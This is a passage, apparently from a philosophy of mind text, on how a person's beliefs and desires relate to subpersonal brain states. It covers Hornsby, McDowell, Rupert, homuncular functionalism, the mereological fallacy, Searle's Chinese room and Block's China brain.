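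Implicit bias is harder to classify. A manager sincerely says that women are as good at engineering as men, but scores an application lower when it has a woman's name on it. If he believes that women are worse engineers, he rejects that belief whenever he considers it, so access fails. Integration is also partial, because whatever lowers his scores may have no effect when he chooses an engineer to design his own house. Some philosophers say that he has contradictory beliefs, while Tamar Gendler has proposed a separate kind of state called an "alief".

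Others hold that the manager's sincere statements settle what he believes. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* examines one argument for this, that only states involved in speech and conscious judgement are sophisticated enough to be beliefs. Marley-Payne objects that the states behind speech and those behind other behaviour both fall short of the ideal. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single belief that explains everything the manager does. We can instead say which questions he answers fairly, which decisions the bias affects, and how far the bias responds to what he learns.

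People usually have access to their delusions. A man with Capgras syndrome may say that an impostor has replaced his wife, but he may also go on eating dinner with the supposed impostor and not try to find out where his wife has gone. His conviction affects his other thoughts and his actions less than we would expect of a belief, and it may survive any amount of evidence. On the view that Helton discusses in *The Revisability View of Belief*, a state that does not respond appropriately to evidence is not a belief. This is stronger than the claim that beliefs *ought* to respond to evidence, which would imply only that the man is irrational.

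In *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions*, Bongiorno considers whether a theory like Mandelbaum's could help show that delusions are beliefs. If people immediately believe any claim they represent to themselves, the man believed his wife was an impostor as soon as the idea occurred to him. That might explain how the delusion began, but we could still ask whether a conviction that stays so isolated remains a belief.

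It helps here to treat the marks of belief as matters of degree. The man's conviction may lead him to lock the bedroom door but not to call the police, and it would still be much better connected than Tom's rule about adjectives. Stich already treats representation this way. He thinks that a state represents something by resembling a belief with that content in its causes, its effects or its role in inference, and that no minimum resemblance is required. If belief also has a vague boundary, some questions about delusions and bias may have no exact answer, but early vision still clearly falls outside it.

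### Regulation and desire

A similar distinction seems to apply to desire. When a person loses water, her blood becomes more concentrated. Cells in her brain respond, and a hormone makes her kidneys retain water. This regulates her body's fluids, but we wouldn't ordinarily say that her kidneys want water. She herself may also feel thirsty and want a drink. In ordinary speech, "thirst" can refer to the bodily need, the feeling or the desire, which makes them easy to confuse.

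Suppose Maya wants a drink during a concert. She can decide to wait for the interval so as not to disturb the people beside her. If the bar is closed, she can look for a tap, ask a friend for water or leave early. If she learns that the tap water is unsafe, she will look for something else. Her kidneys keep conserving water whatever she believes about the tap. Their response can change with her physical condition, but not because she has thought of a better way to get a drink.

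Her desire has something close to each of Stich's marks. She can usually say what she wants, and the desire can combine with a wide range of beliefs to produce different plans. It can also compete with other desires, as it does when she stays in her seat. Some desires are doubtful cases too, since an unconscious desire may not be reportable, and a conscious craving may respond very little to anything else a person wants.

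Wright's remarks on intention suggest another test. A person's intention can show in a failed attempt, or in anything she does because she believes it will help. If Maya walks to a drinking fountain that turns out to be dry, her action still makes sense given what she wanted and believed, and she can then try somewhere else. A kidney can malfunction, but it cannot try something because of a false belief. The rat that avoids its food is harder to classify, because we need experiments to find out how many ways an animal has of getting what it needs.

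### What the whole agent would need

For a set of subpersonal states to give a whole agent beliefs and desires, it would have to give the agent most of the following features, at least to some degree. No individual part would need to have these features.

- **Wide use in reasoning.** The agent can combine a piece of information with many others, and can acquire or lose it through what it learns about other things.
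- **Access.** Unless something interferes, the agent can bring what it believes to mind. Adults can usually also report it, but a test based on speech would exclude infants and cats from the start.
- **General thought.** An agent that can think about a thing and about a property can, within some reasonable range, think of the thing as having the property.
- **Use for different ends.** The same belief can lead to different actions when the agent's desires change.
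- **Response to evidence.** The agent can correct its beliefs, even if it sometimes fails to.
- **Flexible pursuit.** The agent can weigh one desire against another, find new means when the old ones fail, and act mistakenly because of a false belief.

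## How the two levels may be related

People often say that activity in Maya's brain "underlies" her belief that the apple tree is ten metres away, or that states of her brain "compose" the belief. Either word can mean any of five relations, only some of which imply that the belief is made of subpersonal states.

### Identity, parts, realisation, supervenience and enabling

If Maya's belief is identical with a state of her brain, then "her belief" and some phrase from neuroscience name one thing, just as lightning is an electrical discharge and not something further that rests on one. Donald Davidson held that each particular mental event is a physical event, though he denied that strict laws connect the mental with the physical. Identity alone does not imply that the belief is made of anything simpler. If the brain state has smaller states as parts, then so does the belief, and those parts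 may be subdoxastic, although the whole state cannot be, because it is a belief.

The relation of part to whole holds most clearly between things. Nobody in this dispute denies that Maya's visual system is part of Maya, as a wheel is part of a bicycle. It does not follow that a state of her visual system is part of her belief. Similarly, a tyre's being flat is not part of the bicycle's being for sale.

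Checkmate is a simple example of realisation. When a player's king is under attack and has no way out, the arrangement of the wooden pieces, together with the rules and whose turn it is, makes the position checkmate. Shapes on a screen could realise checkmate too. Similarly, if states of Maya's brain realise her belief, she has the belief because those states play the right role. In that sense the belief is made of them, even if none of them is a belief.

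Beliefs supervene on subpersonal states if two agents could not differ in their beliefs without differing in those states. A television picture supervenes on the colours of its pixels in the same way. Many philosophers think that beliefs supervene on subpersonal states together with the agent's surroundings. A woman in another town could have a brain that matches Maya's exactly and be looking at a different but indistinguishable tree. Each would have a belief about her own tree, so their beliefs would differ although nothing inside them did. Even with the surroundings included, supervenience only rules out a difference in beliefs without a difference in what they supervene on, and does not explain why this never occurs. Philosophers can accept supervenience whether they think that beliefs are made of brain states or that they are not made of anything.

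Maya could not believe anything if her heart stopped sending blood to her brain. The blood supply is an enabling condition of her beliefs, but it is not part of them. If the processing in her visual system is also just an enabling condition, it is not part of her belief about the tree either.

Showing that beliefs depend on the brain is not enough to show that they are made of anything in it. Even if beliefs are not identical to brain states, they may still be realised by them.

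### The space of reasons

Autonomists hold that personal-level explanations have their own standards and need not correspond to subpersonal ones. Drayson's entry in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* places Hornsby and McDowell in a "Pittsburgh School" that takes this view. They start from Sellars's "space of reasons", the network of relations in which one thing justifies another.

Maya's judgement about the distance has a place in this network. If her neighbour asks why she thinks the tree is ten metres away, she can answer that her eight-metre hose stopped just short of it. If that reason turns out to be bad, perhaps because the hose was kinked, she ought to reconsider. The activity in her visual cortex has causes and effects, and a doctor may find it abnormal, but it cannot be unjustified. McDowell holds that when we explain someone's thoughts or actions by her reasons, we show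 that they are roughly what they rationally ought to be. Laws of nature describe what does happen, so no collection of them would provide that kind of explanation.

This does not rule out that beliefs are made of subpersonal states, as the chess example shows. Checkmate depends on what the rules allow a player to do, and no law of physics stops anyone from pushing a king onto an attacked square, but the pieces of wood still help to realise checkmate. Autonomists therefore need a further argument, and Hornsby and McDowell each have one.

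### Hornsby on moving a hand

Physicists can explain why a heated gas presses harder on its container, and then explain it again by the motion of the molecules. Hornsby thinks there is no similar second explanation to be discovered about people. Her argument begins with Descartes, who thought the soul moves a small gland in the middle of the brain, which drives a fluid through the nerves into the muscles. The usual objection is that a soul could not push a gland because it is not physical. Hornsby thinks the difficulty would remain if we replaced the soul with a piece of brain.

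Suppose that Maya raises her hand to greet her neighbour. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Maya's hand went up because she wanted to greet her neighbour. What people do often depends in this way on what they think and want.
2. An agent who moves something either can simply move it or moves it by way of something else. In the second case, she has to know how the one thing affects the other.
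3. A soul beside the gland could not move a hand in either way, and nor could a piece of brain. Each is too far away to move the hand directly, and neither has any knowledge of how glands or nerves affect hands.
4. Maya can simply raise her hand.
5. So the dependence of action on thought is in view only when we describe the whole person.

A familiar objection to the first step is that events in Maya's nerves and muscles were already enough to raise her hand, which leaves no causal role for what she wanted. Hornsby replies that we know well what difference thinking makes. The woman at the bus stop would have got on another bus if she had thought differently. Hornsby thinks this puzzles only philosophers who already assume that the thought must be one more event in the chain from nerve to muscle. She admits that more has to be said against the many philosophers who think every causal explanation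 rests on a law of nature, and she refers to Steward for much of it. Her reply therefore depends on an account of causation that her argument does not supply.

The second step is true of agents but not of causes in general. A burning fuse can set off a firework even though a fuse has no knowledge of gunpowder. Physicalists, who hold that mental events are physical events, can say that brain events cause hands to move in the same way, and that they never thought parts of the brain did anything for a reason. Hornsby expects this answer and replies that they have then described only the movement of a hand, which could have happened without anyone moving it, and have left out the action they wanted to explain.

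The third step is about pieces of brain taken one at a time. Perhaps no single piece could try to wave, but many of them, working together in the right way, amount to Maya's trying to wave. Hornsby can reply that a description of all the pieces still mentions nobody who is able to wave. That is true, but a list of where the chess pieces stand doesn't mention checkmate either, even when the position is checkmate.

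In the fourth step, "she just can" may sound like a refusal to explain, especially to a doctor whose patient cannot raise her hand after a stroke. Hornsby does not disagree with the doctor. She thinks subpersonal psychology should find out the properties of our brains "in virtue of which" we can move our arms, recognise faces and calculate. But if Maya can raise her hand in virtue of how her brain is, it is hard to see why she could not also *want* to raise it in virtue of how her brain is, which is very nearly what a defender of realisation believes.

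Hornsby makes a good case that we lose sight of people acting for reasons when we describe only their nerves. But her argument does not rule out that the nerves and their surroundings make it true that someone is acting for a reason.

### McDowell on what makes seeing possible

McDowell's argument concerns perception, and it appeared in his 1994 article "The Content of Perceptual Experience". Noë and Thompson (2002), in *Vision and Mind*, reprint the article alongside the orthodox view that it opposes. On the orthodox view, the pattern of light on the retina does not contain enough information to settle what is in front of us, so the brain has to build up a representation of the scene by something like inference. The psychologist James Gibson rejected this. He thought of seeing as what a whole animal does when it moves its eyes, head and body to explore its surroundings, and McDowell's position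 is close to his:

1. In seeing, features of the surroundings become available to a whole animal.
2. A subpersonal account of vision describes parts of the animal that process information and pass it to other parts.
3. When one part passes information to another, that is not yet a case of anything's being visible to the animal.
4. So a subpersonal account can state what enables an animal to see, but not what seeing is.

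McDowell thinks the same about the rest of our mental lives, including thinking.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn would reject the first step. They argue that the only significant contact we have with the world in perception is the stimulation of our sense organs, so everything else must be a representation that the brain constructs. McDowell accepts that signals have to cross a boundary between the nervous system and the world outside it, but he denies that there is a similar boundary between the *mind* and the world. Dennett once said that the detail we seem to take in at the edge of our vision is in a special memory store. McDowell replies that it is in the part of the world that is open to view, which for Maya is the garden.

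The second and third steps require that subpersonal accounts leave out the animal's being informed, which is less clear. Neuroscientists have written since 1959 of what a frog's eye "tells" the frog's brain, and a state that tells the brain about a fly seems to have the right subject matter. McDowell answers that this is one metaphor of telling, that in another the frog itself is told, and that the two do not compete. Hornsby similarly distinguishes actual from "as if" descriptions. Her word processor behaves as if it believed that she wanted a capital letter after every full stop, but it doesn't believe anything. She thinks that descriptions of parts can be useful in this "as if" way without being true of them. Dennett, on her reading, later gave up the contrast and used "belief" in the same sense for people and chess computers. She answers that we apply a full range of psychological concepts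 to people, but only a few to a thermostat. This difference is large, but it may be one of degree.

The conclusion depends on the word "enable". Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, complains that the word is too vague, since the right air pressure also enables Maya to see. McDowell wants a more informative account of the visual system, one that helps us understand how an animal with that system can be informed of just these features of its surroundings. For example, the difference between the images in Maya's two eyes varies with distance, which helps explain why she can learn how far away the tree is by looking at it, but not how much it weighs.

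Rupert has two doubts about this improved version. First, if the two domains are separate, it is unclear why a structure in one should explain a similar structure in the other. A believer in immaterial souls could also point to matching patterns in the brain, but those patterns would not explain anything about souls. Second, the more closely brain science explains what people can do, the more it can correct what we thought they could do, and the harder it is to go on studying people as if the brain did not matter. An autonomist can answer that the match is no coincidence, because Maya sees *with* her eyes and visual cortex. The autonomist can also accept scientific corrections about what people see without agreeing that the cortex itself sees.

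A further gap is that states of Maya's brain might realise her belief although no description of them explains what believing is. In chess, a description of where the pieces stand does not explain what checkmate is, yet under the rules their standing there is enough for checkmate. An autonomist could reply that the position counts as checkmate largely because of the rules, and that what corresponds to the rules in Maya's case, such as standards of good reasoning and the garden she lives in, is outside her head. If so, her brain states realise the belief only together with many things outside her, but they would still contribute to it in a way that her blood supply does not.

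### The interface problem

In a 2005 textbook, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez used the name "the interface problem" for the question of how everyday explanations of people fit with scientific explanations of their parts. Jerolimov and Jurjako (2023), in *Filozofija psihologije i problem sučeljavanja*, hold that this problem largely defines the philosophy of psychology. The interface problem differs from the mind-body problem, which is about whether minds must be physical at all. Two people could agree that Maya is wholly physical and still disagree about whether an account of her visual system explains her judgement.

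Bermúdez sorted the answers into four pictures of the mind. Each suggests something different about what a belief is made of:

| Picture | How the two kinds of explanation fit together | What a belief is made of |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | They answer different questions by different standards, and no scientific account will join them. | Nothing subpersonal, which at most enables it |
| Functional | Scientists break a person's capacities down into simpler capacities of her parts. | Whatever states together play the role of the belief, possibly many and scattered |
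| Representational | The steps in a person's reasoning match steps in which her brain transforms inner symbols. | An inner sentence, itself made of symbols |
| Neurocomputational | Everyday explanations describe large-scale patterns in the activity of neurons, and may need revising. | A pattern across a network, perhaps with no separate state for each belief |

The second row adds a theory of belief to the method of functional analysis.

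Maya believes that the tree is ten metres away and that it is in blossom. If the representational picture is right, both beliefs should contain the same inner symbol for the tree. On the neurocomputational picture, the same connections between neurons may help store both beliefs along with thousands of others, so no part of the brain is devoted to either one. The functional picture allows both arrangements.

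Some philosophers conclude that there may be no beliefs, because they think our everyday talk of beliefs requires separable inner symbols and they expect brains to turn out to be networks without any. Hornsby thinks an advantage of autonomism is that it blocks this reasoning. If accounts of the brain do not have to repeat our everyday explanations, we have no reason to expect to find the structure of Maya's thinking in her neurons. But if no finding about the brain could count against autonomism, none could give it much support either.

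Drayson denies that autonomists and functionalists are rivals, because she thinks the interface problem arises only for people who use the functionalist version of the personal/subpersonal distinction. Marko Jurjako's *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, written for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, instead treats the two views as competing solutions to one problem. They are rivals at least about belief, since functionalists say that Maya's belief is made of states of her parts and autonomists deny it. Jurjako also calls his view pluralist, because he thinks there are several legitimate ways of relating the two levels. This is consistent with treating the two views as rivals if the right answer can vary from one kind of state to another, as it did for Dennett in 1969. For example, there might be an account of belief in terms of parts but no such account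 of pain. Some positions also combine views that the table separates, such as William Child's, which combines causalism with interpretationism.

### Whether psychology needs a personal level

Rupert would drop the distinction between levels. He denies that beliefs occupy a separate level that we can study while ignoring findings about the brain, and calls the resulting picture of the mind "flattened". He does not deny that people have beliefs, and thinks the best models of behaviour may well include them.

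Rupert criticizes the common practice of setting evidence aside because it is subpersonal. Vision scientists often suppose that someone who sees a waterfall and someone who hallucinates one share an inner state that represents a waterfall. The philosopher Lisa Miracchi holds that seeing things as they are is more basic than any such shared state. She accepts that the two people may share much internally, but says that this is subpersonal and so does not show that they share an experience. Rupert compares this to a molecular biologist dismissing an awkward result from biochemistry because she works at another level. The biologist would have to show that the result does not bear on her question, and he thinks philosophers should have to do the same.

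Rupert's main evidence is the way psychologists build models. In 2005 Marco Perugini published two experiments on attitudes to smoking and to snacks. He measured people's explicit attitudes, which they can state in a questionnaire, and their implicit attitudes, which psychologists infer from how quickly people sort words or pictures into categories. He then tested how well several models predicted what people did. For snacks, explicit attitudes predicted deliberate behaviour and implicit attitudes predicted spontaneous behaviour. For smoking, the effect of someone's implicit attitude on whether she smoked depended on her explicit attitude. Rupert points out that Perugini put both kinds of attitude into his models as causes of behaviour, and that the models did not depend on assigning them to different levels.

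The example is weaker than it looks because philosophers disagree about whether implicit attitudes are subpersonal. If a smoker's implicit liking for cigarettes is one of *her* attitudes, as some philosophers think, Perugini's model contains only personal states and so is not mixed. Rupert's argument is stronger for models that include processes such as edge detection in early vision, which nobody would ascribe to the person.

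The autonomist's best reply starts from what psychologists are trying to explain. A driver who raises her arm at a junction may be waving to a friend or signalling a turn, and the movement could be exactly the same. Anyone who describes it as signalling is already saying what she meant by it, so actions seem to need explanations that give the person's reasons. Rupert answers that the cases differ in their causes, and he sees no need for a second level to explain them. When the driver signals, the causes include representations of the traffic and the rules of the road, and a goal of letting other drivers know where the car is going. When she waves, they include a representation of her friend. When her arm merely twitches, the only causes may be motor commands.

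But an autonomist can ask how Rupert chose the states on his lists. From the many states in the driver's brain, Rupert picked those that make sense of signalling, and he seems to have needed to understand the action first. This reply supports part of the autonomist position, since it suggests that scientists rely on everyday descriptions of people to identify what they study. However, it doesn't justify ignoring the brain when explaining what they have identified.

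Rupert rejects the more modest defence that beliefs depend on physical states and that a scientifically minded philosopher should ask for nothing more. People once told supposed witches from their neighbours fairly consistently, by their warts, ragged clothes and absence from church. Being counted as a witch therefore depended on physical facts, but nobody had the power to curse. Bare supervenience is just as easy to establish for beliefs, so a defender of beliefs has to show that they also help to explain something. Beliefs do this far better than witches, because we rely on them to predict what people will do whenever we arrange to meet someone for dinner. Rupert grants that such predictions often succeed, but denies that their success depends on putting beliefs at a level of their own.

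A mind without separate levels could still contain beliefs made of simpler states. When a belief and an edge detector both contribute to an action, the belief is not made of the edge detector, but it may be made of other things. Peter Carruthers and Keith Frankish have suggested, for instance, that many cycles of fast, automatic processing realise our slow, deliberate reasoning. Rupert finds Frankish's version inconsistent because it places deliberate reasoning at the personal level and implicit attitudes among the fast processes that realise it, but also ascribes implicit attitudes to the whole person. If realisation always joins a lower level to a higher one, the same attitude cannot be on both. Frankish could avoid this problem by giving up the levels while still holding that fast processes realise deliberate reasoning. An attitude might then belong to a person and also help to realise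 her reasoning, just as "Stop" can be a sentence by itself and also part of a longer one.

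## How a whole can think when none of its parts does

None of Maya's nerve cells believes that the apple tree is ten metres away, but some arrangement of many nerve cells could still believe it. A whole can do something that none of its parts does. For example, a string quartet can play a chord while each member plays a single note. If Maya consists entirely of cells, she is another example, because she has the belief and none of her cells does.

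Someone who thinks that Maya has a soul could say that the soul is the part of her that believes. But this denies the premise that no part of her believes, so it does not rescue the inference. To rescue it, they would have to show that believing is more like being wet than like playing a chord, since a coat cannot be wet unless some part of it is.

The opposite mistake is to infer that a person believes that *p* because a part of her carries the information that *p*. Suppose Maya caught measles as a baby and never had the vaccine. Her blood still contains antibodies to the virus, and a lab technician could learn from them that she has had the disease. But her parents never mentioned it, and she believes she has never had measles. The mistake is easier to make when the information is in the brain, as Tom's rule about adjectives is, perhaps because we expect to find beliefs there.

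So a whole may have a belief that its parts lack, and a part may carry information that the whole doesn't believe. Neither example explains how parts that understand nothing could give a whole an ability that none of them has.

### Dividing a task among simpler performers

Suppose we explain seeing by saying that the brain projects a picture onto an inner screen. Somebody then has to look at the screen. Philosophers call this inner viewer a homunculus, Latin for "little man". He will need a screen and a viewer in his own head, and so on without end. Each stage assumes the ability we set out to explain.

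Dennett argued in his 1978 book *Brainstorms* that a theory of mind can include homunculi as long as each is less clever than whatever it helps to explain. A theorist who uses functional analysis this way treats the components as a team whose members get simpler at each step of the analysis, until a machine could do their jobs. William Lycan developed this idea into the theory of mind that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls homuncular functionalism.

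Long multiplication is a small example. Suppose that four clerks multiply 47 by 36 by passing slips of paper to one another:

- The look-up clerk has a printed table of the products of single digits. When a slip with a 7 and a 6 arrives, she finds the entry for that pair and copies out 42.
- The adding clerk has a similar table for the sums of single digits.
- The recording clerk writes digits in whatever column a slip tells her to, and keeps any digit that has to be carried.
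- The dispatcher works down a fixed list of orders about which slip goes to whom.

| Stage | Look-up | Adding | What the recording clerk does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row (47 × 6), right-hand digit | 7 × 6 = 42 | None | Writes 2 and keeps 4 |
| First row, left-hand digit | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 + 4 = 28 | Writes 28, so the row reads 282 |
| Second row (47 × 30), right-hand digit | 7 × 3 = 21 | None | Writes 0 in the units column, then 1, and keeps 2 |
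| Second row, left-hand digit | 4 × 3 = 12 | 12 + 2 = 14 | Writes 14, so the row reads 1410 |
| Total, from right to left | None | 2 + 0 = 2, 8 + 1 = 9, 2 + 4 = 6, 0 + 1 = 1 | Writes 2, 9, 6 and 1, so the total reads 1692 |

Even for 24 + 4, the adding clerk works only with single digits, adding the two 4s and leaving the 2 as it is.

The number 1692 is not in anyone's table. The look-up clerk deals with a 7 and a 6, but never with 47 or 36. The adding clerk supplies the last digit to be written, the 1, by looking up 0 and 1. The recording clerk has the whole answer on her sheet, but she wrote it one digit at a time and need not know that a row of digits stands for a number. The dispatcher's list is the same whatever the numbers are. None of the clerks has to know that the marks are numerals, since each can do her job by matching shapes. Yet with two tables of a hundred entries each, the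 office can multiply any of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers.

The clerks are people and understand a great deal, but their jobs don't use that understanding. An engineer could replace the look-up clerk with switches wired so that pressing 7 and 6 lights up 42. A switch closes because a magnet pulls it, which takes no understanding, so the regress ends there. Ned Block (2007) describes psychological explanations of this kind as ending in processes as mechanical as the basic operations of a digital computer. He calls these processes "so stupid" that an explanation can mention them without assuming what it has to explain.

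Some proposed divisions still leave a part that has to think. If the central executive in the model of working memory has to understand a remark to screen it out as irrelevant, the model has only moved a person's understanding into one of her parts. Psychologists then have to divide the executive's job too, and the multiplication example doesn't guarantee that they will succeed.

The example also leaves open whether the office believes anything. When Tom works out that 47 boxes of 36 tiles contain 1,692 tiles, he can conclude that he has enough for the kitchen floor, send a box back, or tell the builder that her estimate is wrong. The office can do none of this, and it would not notice if a misprint in a table led to an absurd answer. We could add these abilities one by one by hiring more clerks, but whether the office would then have beliefs depends on whether having a belief consists in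 being able to do such things. Another difference is that the marks stand for numbers because we use them that way, whereas Maya's belief is about the tree whatever anyone else decides.

### The mereological fallacy

It would be wrong to say that the look-up clerk multiplied 47 by 36. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that brain scientists constantly make a similar mistake. In their 2003 book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, they called it the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes. Schaal (2005), in *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience*, summarises it as ascribing to the brain psychological concepts that make sense only when ascribed to whole animals. The book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions well-known scientists among their targets, including J. Z. Young, who wrote of knowledge in the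 brain as if it were knowledge in a book, and Brenda Milner, Larry Squire and Eric Kandel, who wrote of memory "stored in the brain".

Bennett and Hacker's argument starts from Wittgenstein's remark that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can see or be blind, or be conscious or unconscious. We learn to apply "judges the distance" to people who look, point, hesitate and fetch the right hose. A visual cortex does none of this, so we have no rule for applying the phrase to it. So "her visual cortex judged the distance" is nonsense rather than false, and so is "her visual cortex tried to judge the distance and failed."

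Few scientists who say that Maya's cortex judges distances infer this from the fact that Maya judges them. They say it because of what they have found in experiments on the cortex. So although the word "fallacy" suggests a bad inference from whole to part, the charge rests on the claim about meaning. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) accept this description of their work, saying that they set out to clarify the concepts that neuroscientists use, not to offer rival theories.

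Dennett replied that the words fit parts of the brain to some degree. He considered it a surprising empirical discovery that these parts do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions", and thought the likeness close enough to justify stretching ordinary usage. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) explains that, on Dennett's view, the psychological descriptions get simpler as we move to smaller parts. A system that picks the more likely of two depths does something like judging, while its parts do something less like it.

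Bennett and Hacker can fairly ask what would count as a part's "guessing" in this stretched sense. Scientists can often answer, for instance that a part guesses if its response follows the odds when the signal is unclear. This gives the word a use, but does not allow them to add whatever else we say about people who guess, such as that they were careless or had good reasons.

Others hold that no stretching is necessary. Carrie Figdor defends literalism, the view that scientists who apply psychological words to parts of the brain mean them literally and are often right. In her chapter *The Nonsense View* (2018), she argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by their own standards, and that neuroscientists who know about it do not accept it. If the rules for a word come from how competent speakers use it, it is hard to see why neuroscientists' usage should not count. But literalism has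 a drawback. Neuroscientists say that some cells in the visual system "prefer" vertical edges, meaning that they fire most when one appears. Such a cell cannot look for vertical edges or give one up for something better. If "prefer" means the same for the cell as for Maya, then saying that Maya prefers something means much less than we usually think.

We do not have to settle this dispute to know whether parts can make up a thinking whole. If Bennett and Hacker are right, we cannot say that any part of Maya believes anything, but a defender of realisation does not want to say that. He claims that *Maya* believes something, just as the office, and not any of its clerks, multiplied two numbers.

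A whole could still think if some of its parts did too. Block imagines such a case in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). Intelligent creatures far smaller than electrons build ships that behave exactly like our elementary particles, and fly them in formation to make oxygen, carbon and other elements. You settle in their region of space, and after a few years of eating and breathing there you consist mostly of their ships. Block thinks you would go on thinking and feeling pain as before, since your nerve cells would still work the same way.

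Some who agree with Bennett and Hacker draw a stronger conclusion. In *Explaining How the Mind Works*, Trigg and Kalish (2011) quote Bennett and Hacker's remark that "it is I who think, not my brain", and argue that processing in the brain is only an enabling condition of thinking. One of their reasons is that people make promises, get married and break the law, and brains do not. That is a good reason to deny that Maya is her brain, but not to deny that processes in her brain realise her thoughts.

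Trigg and Kalish's other reason is that anyone who can use the word "thinking" already knows what thinking is, so no theory could tell them. But people could tell gold from brass long before anyone knew what gold is made of. Trigg and Kalish would answer that having a mind is having certain abilities, not having a substance or a thing, so it is more like having eyesight than having a car. This seems right, but parts can do more than enable an ability, since what the clerks do with the slips is how the office multiplies.

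### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's best-known argument is about machines that handle symbols much as the clerks do. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used it against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, even though the story leaves this out.

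Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and is not even sure that he could tell it from Japanese. Instructions in English tell him how to match symbols by their shapes and which symbols to hand back. Without his knowing it, the first batch contains background information, the second a story and the third questions about it, and what he hands back are answers. The instructions are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The argument runs as follows:

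1. If strong AI is true, anything that runs the right program understands the stories.
2. Searle, in the room, runs the program.
3. Searle does not understand the stories.
4. So strong AI is false. A computer running the program would not understand them either, since it has nothing that Searle lacks.

The first premise only states the view that Searle is attacking. The third is hard to deny, because Searle also answers questions about English stories and can tell the difference. The second is less secure than it looks, because one could say that Searle, rather than running the program, is a component of what runs it, as the look-up clerk is a component of what multiplies.

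According to the systems reply, which Searle heard from researchers at Berkeley, the man does not understand the story, but the whole system does. That system includes the instructions, the stored symbols and the paper he works on. In the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the example "encourages us to focus on the wrong agent".

Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him. He would still not understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system would not either, because it is just a part of him.

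The last step infers that a part lacks something because the whole lacks it, and that kind of inference can fail too. One of the tiny crews inside you in Block's story might understand a language that you don't. Searle could reply that the crews are complete minds that happen to be inside you, while the Chinese system is a man following rules. But whether the Chinese system is a mind is the question at issue.

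Searle also considers a version in which the man contains two subsystems, one for each language. He replies that they are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". That is certainly all the *man* knows about the Chinese symbols, but Searle's opponents will say that the subsystem is distinct from the man and that Searle has described only what the man knows.

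Searle has a better objection, which is that the systems reply gives no reason to believe the system understands, apart from its having a program and giving the right answers. The example was meant to test whether those are enough. He adds that a stomach can also be described as processing information and running a program, so the reply would imply that stomachs understand things. This comparison is weaker, because Chinese speakers can put a new question to the memorised system and learn from the answer without knowing anything about its program. To get an answer about hamburgers from a stomach, someone would have to work out the answer first and then interpret the digestion as expressing it. The weakness of this comparison does not make the systems reply true, and neither side has shown whether the system understands.

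Two further replies change the system. One, from Yale, puts the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot, where, unknown to him, some of the symbols come from the camera and others move the legs. The other reply replaces Schank's program with one that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answers by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In both cases, his opponents can again say that he has looked for understanding in the parts.

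Searle accepts, however, that parts without understanding can make up a whole that understands. He holds that certain brain processes are enough for understanding, and nobody supposes that a single synapse understands Chinese. He even allows that Martians might understand things with brains made of different material. But he denies that a program is enough, because a program specifies only the order in which symbols follow one another, and almost anything can be made to follow that order. He thinks the causal powers of the material also matter, but he does not say which ones, so it is hard to tell what else might have them.

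The argument directly targets understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes a narrow conclusion, that programming a computer does not give it real understanding of language, from a broader one, that human minds are not computational systems. Searle admits he has not proved that his own understanding of English involves no symbol manipulation. But he intends the argument to cover everything with intentionality, the property of being about something, which includes belief. When the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, Searle simply asserted that they do not and that any theory that implies otherwise is false. The Chinese room example is less helpful for thinking about belief than about understanding a language, because a program that only answers questions about stories lacks most of the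 marks of belief anyway. It wants nothing and cannot use what it has stored for any other purpose.

### Block's nation

Block's most famous example in *Troubles with Functionalism* is about a system that would have a much wider range of abilities. It is directed first at machine functionalism, which says that mental states are states in a machine table. Block explains such tables with a machine that sells a Coke for ten cents:

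| Coin | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (five cents) | Gives nothing and goes into S2 | Gives a Coke and goes into S1 |
| Dime (ten cents) | Gives a Coke and stays in S1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel and goes into S1 |

S1 and S2 are defined only by the table, so they could be positions of a lever or anything else that responds to coins in this way. Nobody thinks that the machine in S1 wants a dime. Machine functionalists make a similar claim about a far more complicated table that describes a person.

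Suppose such a table describes you. Block imagines the government of China persuading a billion people to carry it out for an hour. Each person has a two-way radio and handles one entry in the table. One woman's job might be to send a certain signal when satellites overhead display the letter G and a certain input arrives, and then to have the display changed to M. The radios also connect the people to an artificial body that looks like yours. The body moves and speaks as you would, because the system follows your table.

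If machine functionalism is true, the system has your mental states. Block thinks there is at least an initial doubt whether it has any mental states, and "especially" whether it has conscious experiences such as pain. A robot that winces because a billion people are exchanging radio signals does not seem to feel anything.

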